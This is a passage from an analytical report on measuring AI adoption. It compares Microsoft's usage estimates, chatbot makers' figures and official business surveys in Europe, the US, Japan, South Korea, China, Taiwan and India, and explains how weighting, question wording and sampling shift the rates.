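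The table's columns also cover periods of different lengths, so the increases between them can't be compared directly. The world rate rose by 1.5 points in the first quarter of 2026 and by 1.0 in the second, but the first increase is measured from a half-year figure. If each figure is an average over its period, the first increase spans about four and a half months and the second spans three, so the rate grew by about a third of a point a month both times.

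The same caution applies to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The United States' adoption rate rose by 1.7 points in the quarter, more than the global rate did, but the country stayed in 21st place because other countries' rates rose too.

### China after DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful, free AI model in January 2025, and within days its app overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US App Store. Misra and colleagues found that China's AI User Share then rose from 8% to 20%, measured as a three-month average, while the American share stayed at around 25%. China's 20% equaled about 195 million people, which they called the world's largest AI user base.

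The same paper's country table lists China at 15.4% rather than 20% because it averages data going back to late 2024, including months before the surge.

The official count of Chinese users also doubled in the first half of 2025, so there was certainly a surge. But some of the increase in Microsoft's data may have come from people who already used AI. The list of 19 services includes DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but leaves out ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Tencent's Yuanbao. A person who switched from Kimi to DeepSeek in February 2025 would therefore look like a new AI user.

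Microsoft's estimates can also miss growth when people switch apps, which may explain why China's later figures are so flat. Misra and colleagues thought DeepSeek was keeping its new users, but Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025 was only 16.3%, below the three-month average of 20%. It rose by just 0.1 points in the first quarter of 2026, the smallest gain of any economy in Microsoft's table, while official figures show strong growth over the same months. People moving from DeepSeek to Doubao would produce this pattern, because they would disappear from Microsoft's count but still use AI every day.

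There is no sign that Microsoft has corrected the list. Our World in Data lists the same 19 services for the second half of 2025, and Microsoft's report for the first quarter of 2026 still refers readers to the original paper for its method.

Microsoft also has limited coverage of parts of China, which makes the omissions matter more. The mobile factor is unlikely to make up for these gaps, because it is based on web traffic, while Doubao and its rivals are mainly phone apps. It also can only multiply the use that Microsoft sees on desktops, so the estimate would not change if a phone app gained 100 million users who never open a listed service on a PC.

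Blending may be hiding some of the weakness in China's figure. If China's opt-in rate is below average, the rising global rate would have raised China's figure in early 2026. A gain of only 0.1 points would then mean that visits to the listed services by Chinese Windows users had fallen.

Microsoft's 16.3% implies about 160 million Chinese users aged 15 to 64, less than a third of the roughly 500 million implied by CNNIC's official count for December 2025. Different definitions can't explain much of this gap, since both CNNIC and Microsoft count people who used AI only once. Microsoft's estimates also tend to be lower than survey results, but not by enough to explain the gap. Its American estimate is about half the survey rate, and doubling the Chinese one would still give only 33%, while CNNIC's data suggest about 52% for people of working age. QuestMobile's figure of 499 million monthly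 users of Chinese AI apps, which doesn't rely on survey answers, is also far closer to CNNIC's count.

The error therefore almost certainly makes China's rate too low. The overlap calculation has the opposite effect, but it is too small to offset the omission of whole services from the list. Microsoft's series is not enough to conclude that India has overtaken China, even though its figures for early 2026 put India ahead by share and by number of users.

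Misra and colleagues tested their results against Google searches for "ChatGPT", which were unusually common in several developing countries where their estimates also showed strong interest. This test doesn't work for China, because neither Google's search engine nor ChatGPT is available there. They also suggest adding data from firms that track mobile apps, which would work better for China, but the data would need to include Doubao.

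### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures

Traffic estimates can also track a single service. Misra and colleagues compare their results with a World Bank ranking based on visits to ChatGPT per internet user. Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis came top in that ranking, probably because a few heavy users can raise the average in a very small country. Microsoft's method is less affected because it counts a heavy user only once.

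Anthropic's usage index for its chatbot Claude also measures use instead of users. The company divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population:

usage index = share of Claude use ÷ share of working-age population

Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of people, so a country with 4% of the use and 2% of the people scores 2. South Korea scored 3.73 and the United States 3.62. The two countries were also almost tied in Microsoft's estimates for the first half of 2025.

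India accounted for 7.2% of Claude use, second only to the United States, but its large population brought its index down to 0.27. The American index was 13 times India's, while in Microsoft's series the American rate was less than twice India's. The two measures differ partly because Claude is especially popular with programmers, who use it heavily. Coding made up over half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. The index is therefore a better guide to where people do a lot of work with Claude than to how many people have taken up AI.

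In January 2026 Anthropic listed Japan among the five countries with the most Claude use, along with the United States, India, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Japan has about twice as many working-age people as South Korea, so if their totals are similar, Japan's use per working-age person is around half as high. Taiwan has only about 16 million working-age people, too few to make the top five unless each used Claude far more than the average American.

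OpenAI has tended to publicise totals, typically the number of people who use ChatGPT in a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that India had 100 million weekly users, more than any country except the United States. That is about 10% of Indians of working age, below Microsoft's 17.6%. The two figures are compatible, because a count of one service's users in a single week should be lower.

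India is OpenAI's second-largest market by number of users, while South Korea, with about a twenty-seventh of India's population, ranked second for paid ChatGPT subscriptions in late 2025. Neither ranking gives an adoption rate, because the subscriber count excludes South Koreans who use the free version, and the Indian total excludes people who use only Gemini.

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot rank China because they do not offer ChatGPT or Claude there. Some people in China reach these chatbots through a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. A student in Shanghai who connects through a server in Tokyo will probably appear in the data as a user in Japan.

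## How official business surveys produce an adoption rate

Statistical offices ask companies whether they have put an AI system into service. Usage records don't show this, only what people do on their computers. The offices usually draw a random sample from the business register, the official list of a country's firms, and weight the replies to represent every firm on the list. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes a British survey from 2023 that worked this way.

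Weights matter a great deal in business surveys because large firms are rare and statistical offices usually sample them more heavily. In a country with 9,500 small firms and 500 large ones, a sample of one firm in ten would contain only about 50 large firms, too few for a reliable rate. If the office instead surveyed all 500 large firms and 950 of the small ones, it might find 260 adopters among the large firms and 165 among the small. Without weights, the adoption rate would be 425 out of 1,450, or 29%. But each small firm in the sample represents ten, so the better estimate is 1,650 small adopters plus 260 large ones, or 19% of all 10,000 firms.

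### The European tick list

The survey most widely used as a model is the one that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates every year. In early 2025 national statistical offices sent it to 157,000 firms with at least ten employees. The survey excludes agriculture, mining and public services, and the published AI rates also exclude finance. Eurostat wants whoever is in charge of IT to answer or, in a smaller firm, the owner or managing director.

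The main question is "Does your enterprise use any of the following AI technologies?", followed by a list of eight. Any firm that ticks at least one counts as an adopter. Bick and colleagues give the German results for 2025:

| Technology on Eurostat's list | Share of German firms |
|---|---|
| Analysing written text | 14% |
| Generating pictures, video or sound | 14% |
| Turning speech into text | 11% |
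| Generating text, speech or computer code | 9% |
| Recognising objects or people in images | 7% |
| Machine learning for data analysis | 6% |
| Automating workflows or helping with decisions | 4% |
| Moving machines, such as robots or drones, by autonomous decisions | 2% |
| At least one of the eight | 26% |

The eight shares add up to 67%, so the average German adopter ticked two or three technologies.

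With a list, firms don't have to decide what AI is, but the adoption rate depends on what the list includes. Eurostat added the item on pictures, video and sound only in 2025. A firm that used AI only for those purposes would have counted as a non-adopter in 2024 and an adopter in 2025, even if it had changed nothing. Bick and colleagues think this could explain part of the rise in the EU's rate from 14% to 20% that year. They also point out that image and video tools improved enormously over the same months, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from the new item.

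The older items on the list can also capture the use of new tools. According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, a reprint of Eurostat's 2024 results, the share of firms using AI to analyse text rose by 4.0 percentage points in a year to 6.9%. Text mining is decades old, so the share most likely jumped because firms had begun to summarise documents with chatbots.

Eurostat then asks adopters what they use AI for. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it in marketing and sales, 31% in organising the business and 21% in production, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). A fifth of EU firms use AI, so about 4% of all EU firms use it in production.

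A broader question can produce a much higher rate. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of small and mid-sized EU companies in a European Commission survey used AI or "algorithmic management". Algorithmic management covers digital systems that help managers organise work, some of which involve no AI. The survey is also newer than Eurostat's 2025 figures, so growth in adoption probably explains some of the difference.

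### The OECD's rates

The OECD collects results from surveys of this kind across its member countries, again for firms with ten or more employees and excluding finance. It reports that 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. The OECD describes this growth as moderating because the rate rose by 42.4% in 2025, a smaller relative increase than the year before. The annual increase in percentage points grew slightly, from 5.5 to 6.0.

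The notes to the OECD's data give 2023 as the latest year for Japan and 2024 for South Korea. Comparing either country with the 2025 average therefore means comparing different years.

AI use also varies a lot by industry. In 2025, 57.3% of information and communication firms used AI, compared with 36.8% in professional and scientific services. The OECD average excludes finance, and including it would probably raise the figure a little. In the United States, where the official survey includes finance, 33.9% of finance firms use AI, compared with 19.8% of firms nationally.

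The gap by firm size is just as wide. In 2025, 52.0% of large firms (250 or more employees) used AI, compared with 17.4% of small firms, which the OECD normally defines as those with 10 to 49 employees.

### One economy, two rates

The OECD's figures for small and large firms can produce very different national rates, depending on whether each firm or each worker counts equally. In the invented country, 95% of firms are again small and 5% are large, and the large ones employ 40% of all workers. The example leaves out medium-sized firms to keep the sums short.

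Firm-weighted rate = 0.95 × 17.4% + 0.05 × 52.0% = 19.1%

Employment-weighted rate = 0.60 × 17.4% + 0.40 × 52.0% = 31.2%

About 19% of firms use AI, but those firms employ about 31% of workers, assuming that adopters and non-adopters in each size class have the same average number of staff. Many workers at these firms may never use AI themselves.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, including Census Bureau economists, reports that 18% of US firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The two rates differ because firm sizes vary so widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows that 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees and provide only 26.6% of jobs, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employees provide 56.2%.

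Changing the invented economy shows what each rate responds to:

| Invented economy | Large firms, share of firms | Large firms, share of workers | Firm-weighted rate | Employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 40% | 19% | 31% |
| More small firms | 2% | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Original, but every large firm uses AI | 5% | 40% | 22% | 50% |

In the third row, every large firm in the country has adopted AI, but the firm-weighted rate has risen by less than three points. Widespread adoption among companies like Samsung, Toyota or TSMC would barely change this rate.

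The employment-weighted rate responds to adoption by large firms, but it also depends more on how an economy's workers are divided between large and small employers. The second row uses roughly South Korea's split, with four in five workers in smaller firms. With the American split, the rate would be 37% instead of 24%, even though firms of the same size adopt AI at the same rate in both cases. Such a gap between two countries reflects the share of people who work at companies that use AI, and doesn't mean that a Korean firm is slower to adopt than an American firm of the same size.

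The European and OECD surveys leave out firms with fewer than ten employees. Bick and colleagues calculate that dropping the smallest firms would have raised the American adoption rate only slightly in November 2025, from 17.3% to 19.4%. The exclusion could matter far more in India, which has many one-person businesses. An Indian survey with a ten-employee minimum would cover a small and unusually modern part of the economy.

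Weighting can't explain every large gap between business surveys, though. In November 2025 a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives put the American employment-weighted rate at 78%, compared with the Census Bureau's 18%. Weighting the Census replies by employment raises that rate only to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points. The rest must come from who answers and what they count as using AI, although Allen thinks differences in the mix of firm sizes probably account for much of the gap.

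### How a change of wording nearly doubled the American rate

The US Census Bureau measures AI use in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which produces a new figure every two weeks. The sample is about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, and each panel gets the questionnaire once every 12 weeks for a year. The survey covers employers of every size outside farming.

Only about one business in ten replied in the winter of 2025–26, but that was some 117,000 replies, enough to keep random error small. The rate will still be too high if firms that like new technology are more likely to reply, a problem that opt-in panels also have. The bureau also doesn't specify who should answer, and Allen notes that 10% to 11% of respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI.

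From September 2023 the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It chose this wording to capture substantial uses of AI rather than simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025 it replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions" and kept the two-week period. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, gives the rates at the beginning and end of the old series and at the start of the new one. The latest figure comes from the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*.

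| Date | Use counted, in the last two weeks | Share of US firms |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| August 2025 | Producing goods or services | 9.7% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |

The rate roughly doubled between August 2025 and May 2026, rising by 10.1 points, but about two-thirds of that rise came from a change in the survey question. The rate rose by 7.3 points between September and November, when the question changed. It had risen by 3.9 points over the year to September, or about 0.3 a month, and it rose by a little under half a point a month after the change. At that pace, two months of growth in adoption would account for less than one point of the 7.3, which leaves about six and a half for the new wording.

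The share due to wording could be even higher, because figures for a single fortnight fluctuate. Bonney and colleagues put the rate at about 18% in April 2026, only weeks before the 19.8% reading. The Census Bureau found that AI use had grown since December among firms with at least 20 employees but hadn't changed significantly among smaller ones, which are the great majority of firms.

The new question raised manufacturers' rate the most in relative terms, by 159%, which by Allen's figures means from about 5% to 12%. The rate in professional services, which include law and consulting, rose by 47%, from about 23% to 33%. The old phrase already covered a law firm that drafts contracts with AI, because that is producing a service, but it didn't cover a manufacturer's use of AI in the office. In economies as industrial as Taiwan or South Korea, a rate from a broad question could therefore look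 like evidence of AI in factories when much of the use is in offices.

The effect of the reference period is harder to isolate. In the winter of 2023–24, the bureau ran extra questions that listed 18 technologies and covered six months. It found that 8.8% of firms used AI in producing goods or services, compared with 5.0% from the standard question at the time. A longer period can only add users, and a list helps people remember what they have used, but the bureau changed both at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

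### Whether American firms trail European ones

Bick and colleagues argue that American firms only appear to lag slightly behind European ones in the official rates, which show about 17% using AI in November 2025, against 20% in the EU at the start of that year. In early 2025, 7% of American firms used AI in production, compared with 4% in the EU. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, against 32% in the European countries that the economists surveyed.

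Bick and colleagues also estimate what the American rate would be if Eurostat ran the survey. Across Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production. From this pattern they project an American rate of 34% for early 2025, or 30% among firms with at least ten employees. That is far above the 17.3% that the Census Bureau found later in the year with its broad question. They suspect that the bureau still misses many users because its survey offers no list of technologies and may reach people who know less about their firm's IT.

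They are probably right that the American rate is too low for a fair comparison with Europe, but 34% looks too high. "Production" seems to cover fewer uses on the European form, which gives examples such as predicting machine breakdowns and spotting faulty products. An American consultant who writes reports with AI could easily have said yes to the old Census question, while a European one might have ticked only marketing or administration. If so, the American production rate already included uses that the European one left out, and multiplying it by the European ratio counts them twice. The bureau's own change of wording raised its rate by a factor of 1.7, far less than five.

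The two surveys do support the ranking on production, where their questions were most similar, but the American lead there was only three points.

### What workers say and what firms say

For some years, around 35% to 40% of American workers said in surveys that they used AI on the job, while only 5% to 7% of businesses said they used it. Economists wondered whether employees were using AI without telling their employers. The St. Louis Fed now attributes most of the gap to the old Census question, which left out marketing, administration and most other office work.

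European data allow a better test, because Eurostat asks firms in every country the same questions. The 2024 comparison in *From Exposure to Adoption* uses face-to-face interviews with a random sample of workers. Across 31 countries, the shares of workers and of firms using AI had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the two move together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Across 303 combinations of country and industry, the correlation was 0.86. Workers and firms therefore also broadly agree on which industries use AI most, so the match isn't just due to rich countries scoring high on everything.

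Bick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between AI adoption by firms and by workers across 33 countries, using worker data from Eurostat's household survey. The correlation was 0.99 when they used their own worker survey, but that covered only five EU countries, too few to prove much.

A survey of workers and a survey of firms should therefore rank countries similarly, provided each asks the same questions in every country. If an Asian economy ranks near the top on one and near the bottom on the other, the first explanation to suspect is a difference in the questionnaires.

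The worker and firm rates measure different things, even when their levels are similar. In the 2024 comparison, 13.8% of employees in the kinds of firm that Eurostat covers used AI at work, and 13.5% of firms used it. If one employee in a firm of 100 uses AI, the whole firm counts as an adopter, but the workers' rate counts only that one person as a user. Large firms also adopt more often, so the firms that used AI almost certainly employed well over 13.5% of workers, many of whom didn't use it.

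In the United States, workers still report more AI use than their employers do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while 23% had workers who used it for some of their tasks. The 23% of firms where workers used AI employ 41% of the workforce covered by the survey. In November 2025, about 41% of American workers said in a separate survey that they used generative AI for their jobs. If both figures are right and all the workers who use AI are in those firms, every employee there must use it.

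Some of the other users must work for employers that the Census Bureau doesn't survey, such as government agencies. The workers' survey recruits its respondents online, so it may also include too many AI users. Some workers may also use AI without their managers knowing. Allen doubts that this still matters much, since executives report such high rates of AI use at their firms. That argument holds only if the executives' 78% is more accurate than the Census Bureau's 32%.

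## Business adoption figures for the five economies

Japan has the best business data of the five economies, but three surveys between August 2025 and March 2026 put the share of Japanese firms using AI at 27%, 35% and 75%. South Korea runs a large official survey, but its newer figures cover only manufacturers or small businesses. China, Taiwan and India don't appear to publish a national rate based on a representative sample of firms.

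### Where Japan's 75% comes from

The highest figure comes from *地域におけるＡＩ活用を巡る現状* (Japan's Finance Ministry, 2026). HRD, a trade magazine for personnel managers, reported it as three in four businesses in Japan (*AI use at Japanese companies surges*). The ministry did not survey a random sample of businesses, so its figure can't be generalized to all businesses in Japan.

The ministry's regional finance bureaus regularly interview a set of companies for their reports on the local economy. Between early December 2025 and early January 2026, they asked 1,103 of these companies about AI and sorted the answers into categories. The ministry's next survey, *地域企業の人材戦略* (2026), covered staffing at 1,094 firms. Both surveys included 106 firms in Hokkaido, 107 in the Kinki region around Osaka and 40 in Okinawa, so the bureaus evidently interviewed much the same companies both times. Companies that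 repeatedly agree to interviews are probably better organised than most, and more likely to have someone who keeps up with new technology.

Large firms also make up 42% of the sample, although more than 99% of Japanese firms are small or medium-sized. The ministry found that 89% of large firms, 66% of mid-sized ones and 65% of small ones used AI, and it counted every firm equally:

(463 × 89% + 304 × 66% + 336 × 65%) ÷ 1,103 = 75%

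If the sample had the same mix of firm sizes as the country, the result would be close to the small firms' 65%. The regional mix may have the opposite effect. Shikoku, with about 3% of Japan's population, supplied 104 firms, while the bureau that covers Tokyo and its surroundings supplied only 180. If firms in Tokyo use AI more than firms elsewhere, having too few of them in the sample would lower the result.

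The figure of 11% for "about five years ago" comes from firms' recollections rather than an earlier survey. The bureaus asked each firm in the same interview whether it used AI now and whether it had done so five years earlier. A manager may not remember, or may not have thought of a translation tool as AI in 2020. Even so, use has surely grown a great deal since then.

A firm counts as a user even if it makes little use of AI. Of the 831 users, 86% write text with it, 74% search for or collect information, and nearly half use it for only one or two purposes. Among manufacturers that use AI, 37% apply it to production or quality control, equivalent to about 30% of all manufacturers interviewed. The main benefit was shorter working time, reported by 91% of users, while only 6% said that AI had raised their sales. IPA's *DX 動向 2026* (2026), a government-backed survey from mid-2026, also found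 that firms use AI mainly to do existing work faster.

HRD compares the ministry's 75% figure with a survey by the job site Indeed, in which 18% of employees in Japan used AI at work at least once a month. Both figures can be correct, because a company counts as a user even if only one of its employees uses AI.

### The official survey

Japan's figure, the lowest of the three, comes from the best sample. Every year, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications surveys firms with at least 100 regular employees, drawn at random from the national business register. In August 2025 it sent out 6,040 questionnaires, of which 1,540 were undeliverable or came back unusable. It received 2,489 valid replies, 55.3% of the remainder, and weighted them by region and industry. The margin of error for the whole sample is at most 1.9 percentage points.

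The communications ministry found that 27.3% of firms had introduced "IoT, AI or similar" systems or services to collect or analyse digital data, another 10.5% planned to, and 11.8% didn't know whether they had. IoT, the internet of things, means devices such as sensors and cameras that send data over a network.

A firm that uses no AI could truthfully answer yes to this question if, for example, it had a warehouse with networked cameras and a card reader on the door. When the ministry asked adopters what their systems consisted of, 40.5% named surveillance cameras, 33.3% physical security equipment, 28.3% software that reads printed text and 22.4% contactless cards.

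The question can also miss firms that do use AI. A company whose staff draft emails with ChatGPT may well answer no, because it has no system for collecting or analysing data. The survey's nearest category to generative AI is "other (chatbots and so on)", which 52.7% of adopters chose. That is 14.4% of all the firms the survey represents:

27.3% × 52.7% = 14.4%

The same calculation gives 6.0% for 2023 and 8.9% for 2024. The overall rate rose from 16.9% in 2023 to 18.4% in 2024 and 27.3% in 2025, according to the ministry's summary. Chatbots therefore probably account for a good part of the jump in 2025, although their category also includes other uses and a firm can choose more than one category.

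Use differed widely by industry, from 52.3% in finance and insurance to 18.0% in transport and postal services. The rate was 30.6% in manufacturing and 39.6% in information and communication. In real estate it rose from 17.5% to 44.2% in a single year, far more than sampling error can explain. Either many more property companies adopted AI in 2025, or they began to interpret the survey question differently.

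### About a third of Japanese firms

The middle figure comes from Teikoku Databank, a Japanese credit-research company, and is probably the best guide to generative AI use in ordinary firms. The company surveyed 10,312 businesses in March 2026 and found that 34.5% used generative AI, according to Kyodo News' *Over 60% of Japanese firms with more than 1,000 workers use generative* (2026). The rate was 63.6% for firms with more than 1,000 employees and 29.6% for those with five or fewer. Most Japanese businesses have only a few workers, so if these rates are right, the share for all firms is probably closer to 30% than to 35%.

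The Finance Ministry asked about all AI and Teikoku Databank only about generative AI, but that explains little of the gap between 75% and 34.5%. Writing text is a use of generative AI, and 86% of the Finance Ministry's AI users did it, or about 65% of all the firms interviewed. Even among its small firms, about 51% wrote text with AI:

65% × 79% = 51%

This is still well above Teikoku Databank's rate for firms of all sizes, even though Teikoku Databank did its survey later. Most of the remaining gap must come from who answered and how. An official talking to a manager can ask whether anyone in the company uses ChatGPT, while someone filling in a form may count only tools the company has approved.

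A survey of very small businesses also suggests that 65% is too high for small firms in general. *生成ＡＩの活用に関するアンケート調査結果* (Japan Finance Corporation, 2026) covered restaurants, hairdressers, inns and similar businesses in early 2026 and found that only 28.6% were positive about using generative AI. The corporation, a state-owned lender, describes this as a favourable attitude to use, so the share already using it may be lower.

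Two other Japanese figures measure different things from the ones above, although they appear to confirm them. The first comes from Iriya (2026), *「企業IT利活用動向調査2026」から見る日本企業のDX、AI活用、ランサムウェア被害の実態*, which reports that 36% of firms use AI at the level of the business. This happens to be close to Teikoku Databank's 34.5%, but business-level use is a stricter test than any use at all. The sample was also keener on technology. JIPDEC's *企業IT利活用動向調査2026 集計結果* (2026) shows that the 1,107 answers came from an online panel of managers who work on IT, planning or similar matters in firms with at least 50 employees.

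The second figure, which resembles the Finance Ministry's 75%, comes from the communications ministry's 2026 white paper. In it, 68.9% of Japanese respondents said their company had a policy of using generative AI, either actively or in limited areas, up from 49.7% a year earlier. This is a share of respondents to an online survey, and a company can have such a policy without using AI.

Researchers can measure adoption from accounting records instead of questionnaires. Konishi and Kubo (2026), in *生成AI導入初期における中小企業の利用行動*, looked for payments to generative AI services in the cloud accounting data of small and medium-sized Japanese firms from 2022 to 2025. Firms in different industries began paying at about the same time, but use then spread further in some industries than in others, depending largely on how much digital technology they already used. Payment records are more reliable than managers'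 recollections, but they miss the use of free chatbots. The data also cover only firms that keep their accounts online, which probably use more digital technology than other firms.

### The size gap in Japan

Every Japanese survey that compares firms by size finds more AI use in larger firms, but the surveys disagree about how much more.

| Survey | Smallest firms covered | Largest firms covered | Ratio |
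|---|---|---|---|
| Communications ministry, August 2025 | 21.8% (100 to 299 staff) | 62.3% (2,000 or more) | 2.9 |
| Teikoku Databank, March 2026, from Kyodo News | 29.6% (five or fewer) | 63.6% (over 1,000) | 2.1 |
| Finance Ministry, December 2025 to January 2026 | 65% ("small") | 89% ("large") | 1.4 |

The Finance Ministry's gap is the narrowest, as expected if the small firms in its survey are unusually advanced. The communications ministry's gap is the widest, even though its survey excludes firms with fewer than 100 employees. That survey's top group contains only 104 firms, so the 62.3% figure could be off by about nine points either way.

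The official survey's rate for firms with 100 to 299 employees is lower than Teikoku Databank's rate for firms with five or fewer. Larger firms are unlikely to use AI less than tiny ones. The seven months between the surveys would explain some of the difference, but the difference in their questions probably explains more. A shop with three employees can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while a system that collects and analyses data needs a budget and someone to run it.

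### Japan in international tables

The official survey's figures also appear in international comparisons, where differences in method are easy to overlook. ISED Canada's *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, a paper for the G7, uses OECD material to compare AI adoption across member countries. It puts Japan's adoption rate at 16.9% for 2023 and 18.4% for 2024, identical to the communications ministry's figures.

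In the G7 table for 2024, Japan is just behind Germany, at 19.75%, and has three times the American rate of 6.2%. But the Japanese rate covers only firms with at least 100 employees and includes cameras and card readers. The German rate covers firms with ten or more employees, while the American rate covers employers of every size and was still based on the old, narrower question. Japan's apparent lead over the United States is therefore almost no evidence of which country's firms use more AI.

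According to ISED Canada, larger Japanese firms are 2.0 times as likely to use AI as smaller ones, compared with 2.9 times in Germany, 3.9 in France and 4.7 in Italy. If the Japanese ratio comes from the same survey, its "smaller" firms have at least 100 employees and would count as medium-sized or large in Europe. Japan's gap would then look narrow mainly because the survey excludes small firms.

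Japan's adoption figures cannot be reliably compared with the OECD average, because the Japanese survey excludes the small firms that pull down the average elsewhere. The latest Japanese data in the OECD's 2026 report are for 2023, when the communications ministry's series stood at 16.9%. That figure would make Japan look slightly behind the OECD's 2025 average of 20.2%, while the ministry's 2025 figure of 27.3% would make it look well ahead.

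Comparing only large firms removes most of that problem. Weighting the communications ministry's size groups by number of replies gives a rate of about 40% for Japanese firms with at least 300 employees in 2025. The OECD average for firms with at least 250 employees was 52.0%. Large Japanese firms therefore seem to be behind, even though counting cameras and card readers raises their figure. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the Japanese question may also miss chatbots, and asking about them directly could shrink or close the gap.

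### South Korea

South Korea's science ministry and its National Information Society Agency run an official survey of how businesses use information technology. *기업의 인공지능 기술 도입에 영향을 미치는 요인 분석* (Bong, 2024) used replies from 11,601 firms in the 2022 edition to study which kinds of firm adopt AI. The OECD probably also gets its Korean data from this survey.

The OECD's 2026 report shows South Korea's adoption rates for 2021 and 2024 only in a chart, and notes that the structure of the questionnaire changed in 2022. The difference between the two years therefore reflects both growth in AI use and the effect of the new questionnaire, which can't be separated using the totals alone. In the United States, a new question raised the official rate by about seven percentage points within two months. The Korean figure for 2024 is still usable as a measure of the level of adoption, but by the end of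 2026 it is two years old.

Newer Korean surveys show very low AI adoption among manufacturers. In 2025 the Ministry of SMEs and Startups found that 0.1% of small and medium-sized manufacturers had adopted AI and 1.6% planned to, according to Asia Business Daily's *Only 1 in 1,000 Small Manufacturers Have Adopted AI in Production Sites*. Yet 19.5% had a "smart factory", which uses digital systems to run production.

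*For 80% of Companies, AI Remains Out of Reach* (2025), a Financial News editorial, cites a later Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry survey of more than 500 manufacturers. If AI was out of reach for about 80% of them, roughly 20% were using it, some 200 times the earlier rate.

A few months of growth can't explain a difference that large. The wording alone can't either, because the broader American question raised the rate for manufacturers by a factor of only about 2.6. The chamber's survey probably included large manufacturers, which the SME ministry's survey left out. The 0.1% is also so low that the ministry must have applied a strict test, such as a dedicated AI system on the production line. At that rate, even a sample of 5,000 firms would contain only about five adopters. The figure is good evidence that AI systems were very rare in small Korean factories in early 2025, but it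 shouldn't be used as a measure of AI use in Korean business.

The chamber also surveyed 3,000 workers. *Large-SME Gap Widens in AI Adoption* (Jeong, 2026) reports that two in three at large companies used generative AI, compared with half at small and medium-sized ones. That half can include a clerk at a parts maker whose factory has no AI. The gap between large and small firms looks much narrower among workers than in the surveys of manufacturers, since a chatbot costs an employee of a small firm no more than it costs anyone else.

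The figure for small shops and restaurants, by contrast, overstates AI use. According to Herald Business, a survey by the Korea Federation of SMEs found that eight in ten small business owners use "digital or AI technology", but most of them used only food delivery apps, electronic tills and ordering kiosks. Reporting the figure as AI use alone would wrongly make South Korea look like one of the world's leaders in AI adoption.

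### China

China's National Bureau of Statistics doesn't appear to publish the share of firms that use AI. The overview of its annual *Statistical Communiqué* (2026) tracks new technology mainly through production and sales. The communiqué reports that output of service robots rose 16.1% to 18.6 million, output of servers rose 12.6% to about 6 million, and output of industrial robots rose 28.0% to 773,000. These figures don't show who uses the machines, since a server built in China may end up in a data centre abroad.

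China's official AI adoption rates cover only industry. AI use among larger manufacturers is over 30%, according to the mid-2026 report that also gave the count of 700 million AI users. Another figure, 47.5%, is for industrial firms.

Even for manufacturing, the 30% figure is consistent with a wide range of national rates. If, for example, one Chinese manufacturer in ten is large enough to be counted, the rate for all manufacturers could be anywhere from 3%, if no smaller firms use AI, to 30%, if they use it as much as large ones do. The gap in AI use between large and small Japanese firms suggests a rate somewhere in between, but any specific estimate would be a guess.

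In the Japanese communications ministry's white paper, which covers business in general, 95.4% of Chinese respondents said their company had a policy of using generative AI, compared with 82.8% in the United States, 82.2% in Germany and 68.9% in Japan. As in the ministry's survey of individuals, the Chinese sample is probably far better connected than the country as a whole, so the 95.4% most likely describes employees of modern urban companies. Japan's last place is more believable, because Japan also trails the United States in surveys of individuals and in Microsoft's estimates.

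### Taiwan and India

TAITRA, Taiwan's government-backed trade promotion body, has surveyed companies about AI strategy rather than adoption rates. Its *Adopted Strategies for AI Integration* (2024) distinguishes "AI augmentation", using AI to improve existing operations, from "AI industrialization", developing new products and business models around it. Writing marketing copy with a chatbot is an example of augmentation, and developing self-driving vehicles is an example of industrialization.

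This distinction matters more in Taiwan than almost anywhere else, because so many of its companies supply the AI industry. A manufacturer that builds servers for American data centres may earn most of its income from AI without using any in its own offices or factories. It would answer yes in a survey on whether AI is important to its business, but it should not count as an adopter. Chong reports Microsoft's view that Taiwanese workers are moving faster than their companies' strategies, but that does not measure the share of firms using AI either.

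India's official business surveys weren't designed to measure AI use. The Annual Survey of Industries covers registered factories, and the Annual Survey of Unincorporated Sector Enterprises covers small unincorporated businesses outside farming. Both concentrate on output, jobs and costs, and neither covers incorporated service companies, including the big software and outsourcing firms where AI use is probably highest.

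Nasscom, India's technology industry association, publishes an AI adoption index that measures how advanced companies are in their use of AI. The score can rise because existing users do more with AI, even if no new firm adopts it, so it can't be converted into a percentage of firms that use AI.

A national rate for India would also depend heavily on whether it included the smallest businesses. India has more than 70 million unincorporated businesses. If there were one million larger companies and half of them used AI, but none of the unincorporated businesses did, the share of all businesses using AI would be below 1%. A survey of only the larger companies would give 50%.

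### Which figures can be compared

| Economy | Source and date | Firms covered | Use counted | Rate | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
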